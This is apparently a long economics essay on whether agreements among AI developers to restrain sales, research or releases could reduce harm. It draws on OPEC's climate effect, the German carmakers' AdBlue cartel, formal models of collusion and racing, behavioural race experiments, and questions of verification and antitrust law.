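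Rivals who agree on safety can therefore end up providing less of it. But the competitors in Tsoy's result are the businesses that use AI. The provider that develops the underlying model may still invest too little in safety, because its fees do not capture all the benefit of making the model safer. The analysis also explicitly covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. It applies to harms that quickly cost the seller money, and gives little reason to expect competition to prevent a fraud committed years later with a leaked model.

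### From speed to sales

These models support claims about research and release more than claims about sales. If developers share the risk of a catastrophe, competition can make them move faster than they would if they acted together. Whether selling less would also serve society better depends on how it affects users, and most of these models leave users out. Gan's model has no prices or demand, and Polborn's includes only the contestants. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues include a benefit to users, but in their main model two firms split the market without lowering the price.

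A catastrophe that destroys the developers also gives them a reason for restraint that a stock of misuse capacity may not. Suppose that only outsiders suffered in Gan's scenario. A common rule would still end the contest, but the labs would have nothing to fear from speed. Since arriving earlier means earning sooner, their joint profit would be highest at full speed. A sales cartel, by contrast, restrains output even if its members bear none of the harm. (Research costs money in practice, so labs that no longer had to keep up with each other might slow down to save it.)

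The timing of the harm also differs. Gan counts danger only until the end of the takeoff, so a delay that lets safety research catch up can permanently remove most of that danger. By contrast, a one-off delay would permanently reduce the harm from misuse only if defences improved in the meantime.

Restraint on research may even benefit today's users. In Gan's model of the race, 45% of computing power serves customers when developers compete, and about 95% does under the common rule. Customers would get roughly twice as much computing power from the same chips, though they would wait longer for better models. If developers were also allowed to agree on sales, they could leave some of those chips idle to keep prices up, and users would then have slower progress and higher prices.

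## What do cartels in other harmful industries show?

The world's oil cartel has probably slowed climate change by restricting supply, which keeps oil expensive. German carmakers, by contrast, colluded to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned the exhaust. Neither group set out to help the environment, so the difference was in whether they restricted a harmful product or the technology that reduces its harm.

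### Oil

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, is a group of states that limit their oil production to keep the price up. Its members have supplied roughly 40% of the world's oil since the mid-1990s. Carbon dioxide from oil accumulates in the air, so OPEC is the closest real case to a cartel that limits a harm that builds up over time. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* estimates how much more oil people would have burned between 1970 and 2021 if the market had been perfectly competitive.

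The economists built this imaginary market from records of about 41,000 oil fields. They ranked the fields by the cost of producing a barrel, let the cheapest produce first, and capped the share of its reserves each field could produce in a year. Owners still weigh selling now against selling later, like Solow's mine owner, so the price stays somewhat above the cost of extraction. The economists then used an estimate of how buyers respond to price to calculate how much oil is sold each year.

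Oil is much cheaper in the model's competitive market. In 1980 the real price was $94.90 a barrel, compared with $11.10 in the model. Over the whole period, competition would have added 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to about four years of the world's current emissions from oil.

An oil cartel reduces how much oil people burn, but it also shifts production to producers outside the cartel, whose oil tends to be dirtier. A barrel of Saudi oil causes about 0.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, counting extraction, refining and burning, while a Canadian barrel causes 0.63. The economists valued both effects using two estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

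| Damage avoided, 1970–2021, in billions | At $250 a tonne | At $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Less oil burned | $5,586 | $4,245 |
| Dirtier oil burned | −$1,512 | −$1,149 |
| Net | $4,073 | $3,095 |

The net total of $4,073 billion works out at only about $60 for each tonne avoided, presumably because of discounting. *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC’s Collusive Behavior* (2025), NBER's summary of the study, gives this figure as the carbon price.

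Holding back cheap oil also makes the remaining oil more expensive to produce. The economists estimate the cost of this misallocated production at $916 billion. Subtracting it from $4,073 billion leaves about $3.2 trillion, but this doesn't count what buyers lost by going without oil, so it is not the net benefit to society. The economists say the environmental gain exceeds all the welfare losses from market power, though they don't give a net figure.

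The break-even test used for the dry cleaners can be roughly applied to oil. An average barrel causes 0.544 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which does $136 of damage at $250 a tonne. The barrels that buyers gave up in 1980 were worth between $11.10 and $94.90 to them. The study's straight demand line puts the average at $53, or $42 above the competitive price. Ignoring the extra cost of production, giving up those barrels was therefore worthwhile if a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than about $77 of damage. The price gap in 1980 was unusually large, and a smaller gap would give a lower threshold.

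Only part of the avoided emissions is due to OPEC, because the imaginary market removes every distortion, including taxes and subsidies, many of which would exist without a cartel. Royalties and production taxes alone make up about half of what producers spend. In an earlier paper, *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, three of the same economists tried to isolate OPEC's effect. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017) attributed only 14% to 22% of the misallocation between 1970 and 2014, or $105 billion to $163 billion, to OPEC's market power. They did not isolate its effect on emissions.

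Much of the benefit may also be temporary. Oil left in the ground can be burned later, and in the study's model owners eventually empty every field. The totals count the emissions avoided up to 2021 but not any extra emissions from burning the leftover oil later. OPEC will have only delayed the damage, rather than prevented it, unless people switch to other energy before they burn that oil.

Even the full estimate, a net saving of $4,073 billion, is only about 6% of the damage that oil would have done in a competitive market. The study also measures only the effect on the world as a whole, and leaves out how much money OPEC took from countries that import oil. Its strongest result is that a cartel with no interest in the climate reduced emissions substantially, even after allowing for dirtier oil from producers outside the cartel.

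### Diesel cars

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air for everyone nearby. Many diesel cars remove most of these gases by adding AdBlue, a urea solution, to the exhaust. According to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, AdBlue is fundamental to cutting these emissions by 90%.

The AdBlue comes from a separate tank that someone has to refill. If a 10-litre tank has to last 10,000 km, the car can use one litre per 1,000 km. A 20-litre tank would allow twice the dose, or the same dose over twice the distance, but would cost more and take up more room.

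On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small AdBlue tanks with a range of 10,000 km in cars for the European market, according to a case summary by the European Commission (2021), which enforces EU competition law. They also exchanged information about how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. The collusion continued until October 2014.

In July 2021 the Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, as Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) reports. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before fined companies solely for colluding to restrict technical development.

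The law limited emissions, but carmakers could choose to make cleaner cars than it required. The Commission called this "over-fulfilment" in reasoning reproduced by EUbusiness. By coordinating, the companies removed the uncertainty about how far each would exceed the legal requirement. A company that knows its rivals will not offer much cleaner cars can avoid the expense of making them without losing customers.

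The Commission treated the agreement as harmful by its nature, so it did not have to prove how much extra pollution resulted. It also did not determine whether the cars met the legal standards, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. The case is good evidence that companies may collude to hold back a remedy, but it does not show how much pollution this caused. Without the agreement, some companies might have used larger tanks to offer a longer range instead of cleaner exhaust.

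The same companies also cooperated in ways that the authorities accepted. A letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) lists eight kinds of cooperation that its competition department saw no reason to investigate further. For example, the companies had standardised the tank opening so that drivers could use any AdBlue pump or bottle. They had also written joint minimum quality requirements for parts, though each company remained free to demand more.

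AI developers could make either sort of agreement. An agreement to test every new model for at least a month would still let a cautious developer test for longer, but an agreement to test for no more than a month would limit the remedy, even if developers called it a common safety standard. Where the law requires little, almost all safety work goes beyond the legal minimum, so an agreement to cap it could do a lot of damage.

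Doing less safety work could also cancel the benefit of selling less. In the illustration with four developers and harm of 0.5 per unit, total welfare is 0.125 under a cartel and 0.08 under competition. The cartel's advantage would disappear if less safety work raised its harm per unit by 18%.

### Agreeing on safety or on output

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, found that when customers are willing to pay for more sustainable products, an agreement on output can be better for society than an agreement on sustainability, which corresponds to safety in the case of AI.

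Their model has two firms whose products are similar but not identical. Each firm first chooses how much to invest in sustainability, such as cleaner energy or better conditions for farm animals, and then chooses how much to sell. The price of the first firm's product is

p₁ = *a* + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂.

v₁ is the sustainability of its product, q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' sales, and γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constant *a* sets the level of demand. A sustainability level of v costs a firm *r*v²/2, so *r* measures how expensive sustainability is.

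Schinkel and Spiegel compare competition with agreements on sustainability, on output and on both. The table below illustrates their formulas with γ = 0.5, *r* = 2 and *a* one unit above the cost of production. The last column extends their model by assuming that each unit sold does harm of 0.5 − v to outsiders, so an improvement that pleases buyers also reduces the harm.

| Illustration, two firms | Sustainability | Total output | Consumer surplus | Total profit | Harm to outsiders |
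|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.370 | 0.23 |
| Agreement on sustainability only | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.381 | 0.29 |
| Agreement on output only | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.370 | 0.15 |
| Agreement on both | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.400 | 0.24 |

Firms invest less when they choose their investments together, as in the Cournot example based on Tsoy's work. In that example, a sustainability agreement cuts investment by 30% and leaves both buyers and outsiders worse off. The carmakers' agreement was of this type.

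An agreement on output works differently because it keeps the profit on each sale high. The firms can no longer compete by selling more, but the one with the more attractive product gets a larger share of the agreed sales, so each has more reason to invest. Outsiders benefit both because output is lower than under competition and because each unit does less harm.

If the firms agree on both output and investment, they sell 21% less than under competition, which reduces harm. But they also invest less, which leaves outsiders slightly worse off than under competition.

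Buyers usually lose from an agreement on output. Schinkel and Spiegel find that buyers gain only if the products are close substitutes (γ above about 0.56) and improving sustainability is cheap enough. The improvement in sustainability then attracts so many buyers that the firms sell more than they would if they competed.

Firms may have the least reason to make the agreement that helps outsiders most. In the illustration, an agreement on output alone raises profit by less than 0.001, because the firms spend almost all the extra income trying to out-invest each other. An agreement on both output and investment raises profit by 0.03. *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, a later extension, lets investment affect production costs as well and finds that output agreements are not profitable for the firms when they benefit consumers.

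A rule that allowed an output agreement only if buyers lost nothing would not solve this. The firms would have to sell as much as competitors do, and in the illustration their investment would fall from 0.27 to 0.25. Competitors invest partly because a better product makes the rival sell less, and that reason disappears once the rule fixes how much each firm sells.

Schinkel and Spiegel's ranking can also change if one firm's investment benefits the other. When products are half-similar, as in the illustration, an agreement on sustainability raises investment above the competitive level if each firm's investment improves its rival's product more than a quarter as much as its own. Basic AI safety research could well meet this condition, since every developer can use a published method for detecting deception in models. A safeguard built into one company's product, which is more like the carmakers'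 tanks, is less likely to meet it. The economic case is therefore stronger for joint safety research than for an agreement on how much each developer will protect its own product.

The ranking also depends on buyers paying for the improvement. Businesses will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes with their customers' refunds. They have much less reason to pay a developer to stop its other customers from committing fraud, and the fraudsters would pay to avoid such safeguards. If buyers place no value on an improvement, the firms in this model do not invest in it, whatever they agree on, so only lower output could reduce the harm.

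### Which users a higher price removes

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.46 tonnes of carbon dioxide whether it fuels an ambulance or a racing car, so a high price can reduce emissions by removing the least valuable uses first. Most AI users may do no harm while a few do a great deal, so the effect of a high price on harm could depend on who stops buying.

Suppose four competing developers form a cartel and cut their total output from 0.8 to 0.5, as in the earlier illustration. Suppose also that 5% of use under competition is malicious and causes all the harm. Fraudsters are less likely than students to cancel when the price rises, so malicious use might fall by only 5%.

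| Illustration, N = 4 | Competition | Cartel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use | 0.76 | 0.462 | −39% |
| Malicious use | 0.04 | 0.038 | −5% |
| Total output | 0.80 | 0.50 | −37.5% |

If malicious use does total harm of 0.4 under competition, the cartel avoids only 0.02 of it. Users and developers together lose 0.105, so the cartel leaves society worse off by 0.085. When harm fell in proportion to output, the cartel left society better off by 0.045 for the same total harm under competition.

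The break-even harm therefore depends on which users leave. Let *x* be the share of the harm that the cartel's price removes. Total harm under competition is 0.8 times the average harm per unit, *d*, so the cartel does better if 0.8*xd* is greater than 0.105, or

*d* > 0.13/*x*.

If the cartel's higher price cuts harm by 37.5%, the same as output, the threshold is still 0.35. If it cuts harm by 5%, the threshold is 2.6. The average unit sold under competition is worth only 0.6 more than it costs, so at that level of harm society would be far better off without any AI. If the higher price cuts harm by less than about 22%, the cartel does better than competition only when AI under competition does more harm than good.

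But some malicious users are very sensitive to price. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent from each message may stop if the cost of writing messages rises slightly. If all the harm came from users like this and the cartel's price drove them all away, the threshold would fall to 0.13. Higher prices therefore work better against bulk spam than against targeted fraud or cyberattacks, where one success can pay for a lot of AI use.

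Delaying the release of a dangerous capability differs from restraining sales because nobody can buy early access. Even a criminal willing to pay a hundred times the normal subscription has to wait. If the capability is worth more to criminals than to other users, withholding it could reduce harm by more than it reduces useful output. The argument about price-insensitive users may therefore not apply to delayed releases, though it does count against restraining sales.

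### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

To value OPEC's effect, economists needed the number of barrels, the emissions per barrel and the damage per tonne of emissions. They disagree about the damage, but they can measure the barrels and estimate the emissions from engineering data. An AI developer can measure how much people use its service but often can't tell which uses were harmful. A fraud may be discovered years later, and the same request can help a security researcher or a thief. So nobody can multiply AI sales by a known harm per unit, as the oil study does with barrels.

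AI misuse also doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of AI sold. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but an attacker who has learned a method from a model can use it repeatedly and teach it to others. Similarly, lower sales don't make the theft of a model's weights proportionally less likely.

Outsiders could offset much more of the benefit of restraint in AI than in oil. Canada's oil is only about 17% dirtier per barrel than Saudi Arabia's, mainly because most emissions come from burning the fuel. Even so, dirtier production cancelled 27% of the benefit of burning less oil. The harm from two AI models can differ far more if only one has safeguards. Suppose the four developers cut their output by 0.3 units and customers replace 0.1 of those units with services from outsiders. If those services do three times as much harm per unit, total harm does not fall.

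High prices can also attract new producers outside a cartel. The oil study takes each field's discovery date as given, although high oil prices encourage companies to look for more. Expensive AI would likewise attract new developers, who could build models without having to find a scarce resource.

Joint restraint can fail to reduce harm even when the companies outside the agreement are no dirtier than those in it. Schinkel and Spiegel describe a plan by Dutch energy companies to close five coal plants, which provided about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The plants' emission permits would have remained valid under the EU's trading system. The Dutch competition authority concluded that other companies would use the permits to emit the carbon dioxide instead, and Dutch customers would pay more for electricity.

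## Would an agreement to restrain output hold?

Members of a cartel earn more together than they would as competitors, but each could earn even more by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. If no court enforces the agreement, a member keeps it only when cheating would cost more later than it brings in now. Developers outside the agreement are not bound by it and gain from the members' restraint.

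### The temptation to cheat

In the textbook model, a cartel of N identical developers sells half a unit in total, so each member sells 1/(2N) and earns 1/(4N) per period. If one member cheats while the others keep to their quotas, its most profitable output is (N + 1)/(4N), which earns it ((N + 1)/(4N))². If the others notice after one period and permanently return to competing, each developer then earns 1/(N + 1)² per period.

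Let *w* be the weight that a developer puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if

1/(4N) × 1/(1 − *w*) ≥ ((N + 1)/(4N))² + 1/(N + 1)² × *w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ (N + 1)² / ((N + 1)² + 4N).

With four developers, each earns 0.0625 per period in the cartel, 0.098 in the period when it cheats and 0.04 in every period after that. A developer that cheats gains 0.035 once and loses 0.0225 in every later period, so the cartel holds only if each developer gives next period's profit at least 0.61 times the weight it gives this period's. The minimum is 0.53 with two developers and 0.75 with ten.

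A period here is the time the others need to notice cheating and respond. A developer that demands a 15% return gives next year's profit a weight of 0.87, so four such developers could sustain the agreement even if each period lasted three and a half years. The weight also depends on how likely the market is to last in its present form. If a developer sees a 30% chance each year that a breakthrough or a new law will overturn the market, its yearly weight falls to 0.61, about the minimum needed to sustain the agreement when a period lasts one year.

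The threat of renewed competition is also a weaker deterrent if the agreement is strict. A cartel's output maximises its members' joint profit, so a safety agreement that allowed less output would earn its members less, and they would lose less if it collapsed.

| Illustration, N = 4: total output agreed | Profit of each member | Profit of a cheat in the first period | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
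| 0.65 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 (cartel) | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.181 | No weight is enough |

If each unit does harm of 0.8, the best output for society is 0.2. At that output, the members earn exactly what they would earn by competing, so they would lose nothing by returning to competition. The threat of that return can sustain mild restraint, but not the severe restraint needed when a product is very harmful.

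An agreement is even harder to sustain when members can cheat in secret. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that somebody has cheated or that demand has dropped. If the members ignored low prices, everyone would cheat, so they have to respond by competing for a while. In Green and Porter's equilibrium nobody ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough.

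A simplified version shows how costly this can be. Suppose that four developers have a weight of 0.95 per period, that the market looks weak by chance in one period out of ten, and that it looks weak in six out of ten if somebody cheats. Each spell of competition then has to last six periods to deter cheating. The developers would spend 38% of their time competing, although all of them had kept their word. (The example assumes that chance slumps leave average profits unchanged.)

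Unequal developers find it harder to reach an agreement. Suppose one of the four has a unit cost 0.1 lower than the others. It would earn 0.078 per period under competition. If the cartel divided its half unit equally, this developer would earn only 0.075, so it would refuse to join however patient it was. It would join if quotas were proportional to competitive sales, but it would then need a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.61. Every new model can change the developers' relative positions, so they might have to renegotiate the quotas often.

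A large prize for the first to break through can tempt even patient developers to cheat. With a weight of 0.9 per year, cheating on sales alone would leave one of four equal developers 0.17 worse off overall. But if the developer also cheated on research to improve its chance of winning a prize worth 2.5 (ten years of the whole cartel's profit), an extra 7 percentage points would be enough to make cheating profitable. In Gan's scenario, where a one-year lead gives a lab 2.5 times its rival's odds, one of four equal labs could gain those 7 points with a secret lead of four to five months.

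### When rivals fear the same disaster

Rivals may also hold back because a disaster would ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a rate *g*, a fraction of their top speed. A disaster can strike only while a firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and the chance of one per year can grow with the gap between the more capable firm and the threshold. If a firm pauses when its system is already too capable, the system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

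Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The two firms can race, developing at top speed forever, or pace, advancing together along the threshold. To compare the two, the model uses an effective hazard, λ, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold as valuable to the firms as it actually is.

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no Markov-perfect equilibrium keeps two firms pacing forever from the threshold.
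- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit on the hazard is the extra growth in each firm's profit when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth more to each firm than pacing, even after counting the danger. Neither firm can prevent the other from racing, because a firm at top speed never falls behind and so earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does.

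In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but each wants to pace only if the other will. A firm that slows down while its rival always races gives up its position and gains only a brief period of safety. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5% of its expected profit by slowing down alone. Above this range, the danger is so great that a leading firm gains from a short slowdown even if its rival never slows.

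Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%, that safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and that they discount the future at 15% a year. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The limits are then 5% and 15% a year. (These inputs are invented. The results follow from the paper's formulas.)

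| Illustration: hazard per year above the threshold | Equilibria | Greatest lead over safety at which tied firms still pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 6% | Racing and pacing | 5 months of development |
| 10% | Racing and pacing | 19 months |
| 20% | Pacing | 31 months |

The last column applies to two equally capable firms that have already passed the threshold. If they are just past it, they pause, because safety will soon catch up and they can then pace without risk. If they are far past it, they race. At a hazard of 10%, firms that are 19 months ahead of safety would have to pause for more than three years. Their profits would not grow during the pause and a disaster could still strike, so racing is worth more to them than waiting. Firms therefore stop caring about safety when they have neglected it most, so an agreement to pace would be easier to keep if developers made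 it early.

To slow down, a leader also has to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at top speed until it catches up, and the leader either waits for it or races ahead. A leader that wanted to slow down and stay ahead would need a way to hold its rival back, which the model does not include.

Threats do not make pacing possible at a lower hazard. Suppose both firms promise to pace and threaten to race forever if either breaks the promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this works if and only if both firms already prefer pacing to racing, so the lower limit remains 5%. Firms that can negotiate might still not choose to pace. At a hazard of 6% or 10% in the illustration, both could earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

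The firms weigh the danger only against their own profits. At a hazard of 4% a year, they race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 33%. People who own no shares in the developers might want them to slow down at a far lower hazard. As in Gan's model, firms have no reason to slow down if only outsiders suffer.

### What a single outsider can undo

Suppose five identical developers compete over sales and four of them form a cartel. The four then act as one seller with one rival.

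| Illustration, five developers | All compete | Four form a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the four together | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Output of the fifth | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Total output | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Profit of each of the four | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Profit of the fifth | 0.028 | 0.111 |

The outsider sells more because the price is higher, which offsets half of the members' cut. The four members gain nothing, while the outsider's profit quadruples. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds described this problem in a 1983 study of mergers. In the textbook model, a merger or cartel can be profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms. If there were two outsiders instead of one, each of the four members would lose 23% of its profit by joining the cartel.

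Society could still gain from the four-member cartel. If every developer's output is equally harmful, the cartel serves society better than competition when each unit causes more than 0.25 of harm. But the members would have no financial reason to form it. And if the outsider's services did twice as much harm per unit as the members', total harm would not fall.

In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors asked which cartels would survive if firms were free to join and leave. In their model the cartel sets the price, and outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. They proved that at least one stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite.

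An agreement that holds may include too few firms to reduce output much. In a simple version of the model, demand is a straight line and each firm's costs rise with the square of its output. With five firms, a cartel of all five is barely stable and cuts total output by about 45%. With six firms, only a cartel of three is stable. It cuts total output by less than 4%, and the three firms outside it gain more from the higher price than its members do.

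The six could try to solve this by agreeing that the whole cartel will dissolve if anyone leaves. Each earns nearly four times as much in a full cartel as under competition, so all six would stay if they believed the threat. But if one did leave, the other five would still earn twice as much by staying together as by competing, so they would be tempted not to dissolve the cartel.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

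Developers outside the agreement can offset a cut in output only with services they can provide themselves, so how much they replace depends partly on how far they trail the leaders. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven. These gaps are only a rough guide because a single release can change them.

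Open-weight models put an especially tight limit on a cartel's prices. Anyone with enough computing power can host them, so competition among hosts should keep their price near cost. If customers value an open model at 0.1 less than the cartel's, they will switch once the cartel charges more than 0.1 above cost.

Suppose customers in the four-developer illustration value an AI model 0.03 less (an invented figure) for each month it trails the frontier.

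| Illustration: lag of the best open model | Margin, four competitors | Margin, cartel of four | Cut in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 14 months | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 7 months | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 3 months | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

With a lag of seven months or less, an agreement to restrain sales would achieve almost nothing here. The offset in the table is probably too high, though. Some businesses will not trust a model from a little-known or foreign developer, and others need the best model available at almost any price. The hosts would also need enough chips to serve the new customers, and US export controls make advanced chips harder to get in China. But people who want to misuse AI have an extra reason to choose open models, because no developer can close their account.

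An agreement to delay research can hold back a capability only until outsiders reach it, which would take Chinese developers about seven months. At a discount rate of 5%, that delay reduces the present value of a permanent harm by about 3%. If defences improve by 20% a year, the yearly harm is also about 11% lower when the capability arrives. The delay could be longer if outsiders depend on copying the leaders, because slower leaders would give them less to copy. It would be shorter if the leaders' restraint drew investors and researchers to the outsiders.

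The leaders would also fall behind if they paused for longer than their lead over a rival outside the agreement. If that rival started seven months behind and kept up its pace, a year's pause would put it five months ahead. The leaders could foresee this, so they would probably agree only to short pauses, or insist on the right to resume when an outsider came close.

### How people behave in a race game

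Theories of cartels assume that firms calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by pairing strangers online and having each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

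The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In this game, mutual restraint benefits both players but is easy to exploit. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 27 units when the maximum risk is 60% and only 7 when it is 90%. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize at little risk and can expect about 100 units, while the rival gets 9.

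Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. The 10% group is hard to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and over two-thirds of its members came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group.

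The opponent's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that one developer's defection can end everybody's restraint, but the researchers found the pattern by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn that it may not be causal.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the statistical analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

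The players could not communicate, so the experiment tests unspoken restraint rather than an agreement. They risked a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt nobody else. Every group faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. It does show that many people fail to reach a cooperative outcome that would pay both sides several times more.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was close to the human average, but its choices, unlike people's, hardly depended on its opponent's previous move.

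A model can choose a plausible move without keeping track of the game. Another model tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Instructions also strongly affected the models' choices. Telling a model to play as a highly risk-seeking executive, instead of a very cautious one, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

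Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Neither of the two models in these races became steadily more or less safe as the number of players grew. These results are weak evidence about whether companies would keep an agreement. They are more relevant if companies let AI agents make such choices, because an agent's restraint could depend on the wording of its instructions.

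### How long real cartels last

In 2006, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of real cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. But many collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and some last for decades. The German carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks lasted just over five years, and OPEC has existed since 1960.

Cheating ends some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that new competitors and changing market conditions cause more trouble. In a later study of international cartels (2011), they found that cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to break up on their own, while cartels that had arranged in advance how to compensate members when demand shifted were less likely to. This fits poorly with the textbook view that the threat of punishment holds a cartel together.

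On this evidence, AI is a difficult industry for a cartel, because new developers keep entering and the product changes within months. But the authorities caught most of the cartels that economists can study, and prosecution ended many of them. A legal agreement might last longer, and cartels that nobody discovered may have lasted longer too.

Restraint could do some good even if the agreement did not last. In the first illustration of accumulating harm, each unit left unsold avoids all the damage it would have done in later years, even if the agreement has collapsed by then. But a temporary agreement may only delay the crossing of a threshold. Under a permanent cartel, the stock would never reach a threshold of 6, but if the cartel broke up after five years, the stock would reach it after 16 years, compared with 14 without an agreement.

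### What verification changes

Faster detection gives a lab that cheats less time to benefit. In the example with the large prize, a secret research lead of four to five months was enough to make cheating worthwhile, because it added 7 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning. If inspectors exposed the lead after one month, it would add only 1.4 points, too little to make cheating worthwhile.

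More accurate detection also prevents some needless price wars. In the example based on Green and Porter's work, the market looked weak by chance in one period in ten, and developers spent 38% of their time competing even though all of them had kept their word. An inspector who cut false alarms to one period in fifty would reduce that to about 7%.

The same applies to firms that fear a common disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. In the earlier illustration, pacing survives a delay of up to one year at a hazard of 6% and nearly six years at 10%. Above the upper limit of 15%, it survives any delay. The paper suggests that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation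 METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

When trust is low, monitoring has to improve a lot before it helps. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which continued racing brings disaster within a year on average. Each firm may believe that its rival has only about an 8% chance of being rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. Both firms may still stop on an agreed date if each would take more than about 2.3 years on average to learn that the other has stopped, because waiting for proof is too dangerous.

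If the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for the proof, so neither stops and disaster is certain. If it takes less than seven months, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a large improvement would secure. These figures assume an extreme level of danger, but firms would be tempted to wait for proof at lower levels too.

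Some limits are easier for inspectors to check than others. Prices are public, and an accountant can verify sales. Inspectors could measure the computing power used in a large training run, but would find it harder to tell whether a small team had discovered a more efficient method. Developers might therefore keep to an agreement on training runs but compete on research that is harder to monitor.

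The information that exposes cheating on safety can also help a cartel keep prices up. If each developer could see its rivals' customer numbers and sales plans, it would soon notice a secret discount. An independent inspector could avoid much of this risk by reporting only whether each developer had stayed within the limit.

Inspectors can examine only the developers that let them in. Even if they monitored four members perfectly, a fifth developer outside the agreement could double its sales, and nobody can inspect every computer that runs a downloaded model.

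## Does antitrust law allow developers to agree on restraint?

Commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating help an agreement hold. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that they would also help a plaintiff prove in court that competitors had an agreement and what its terms were.

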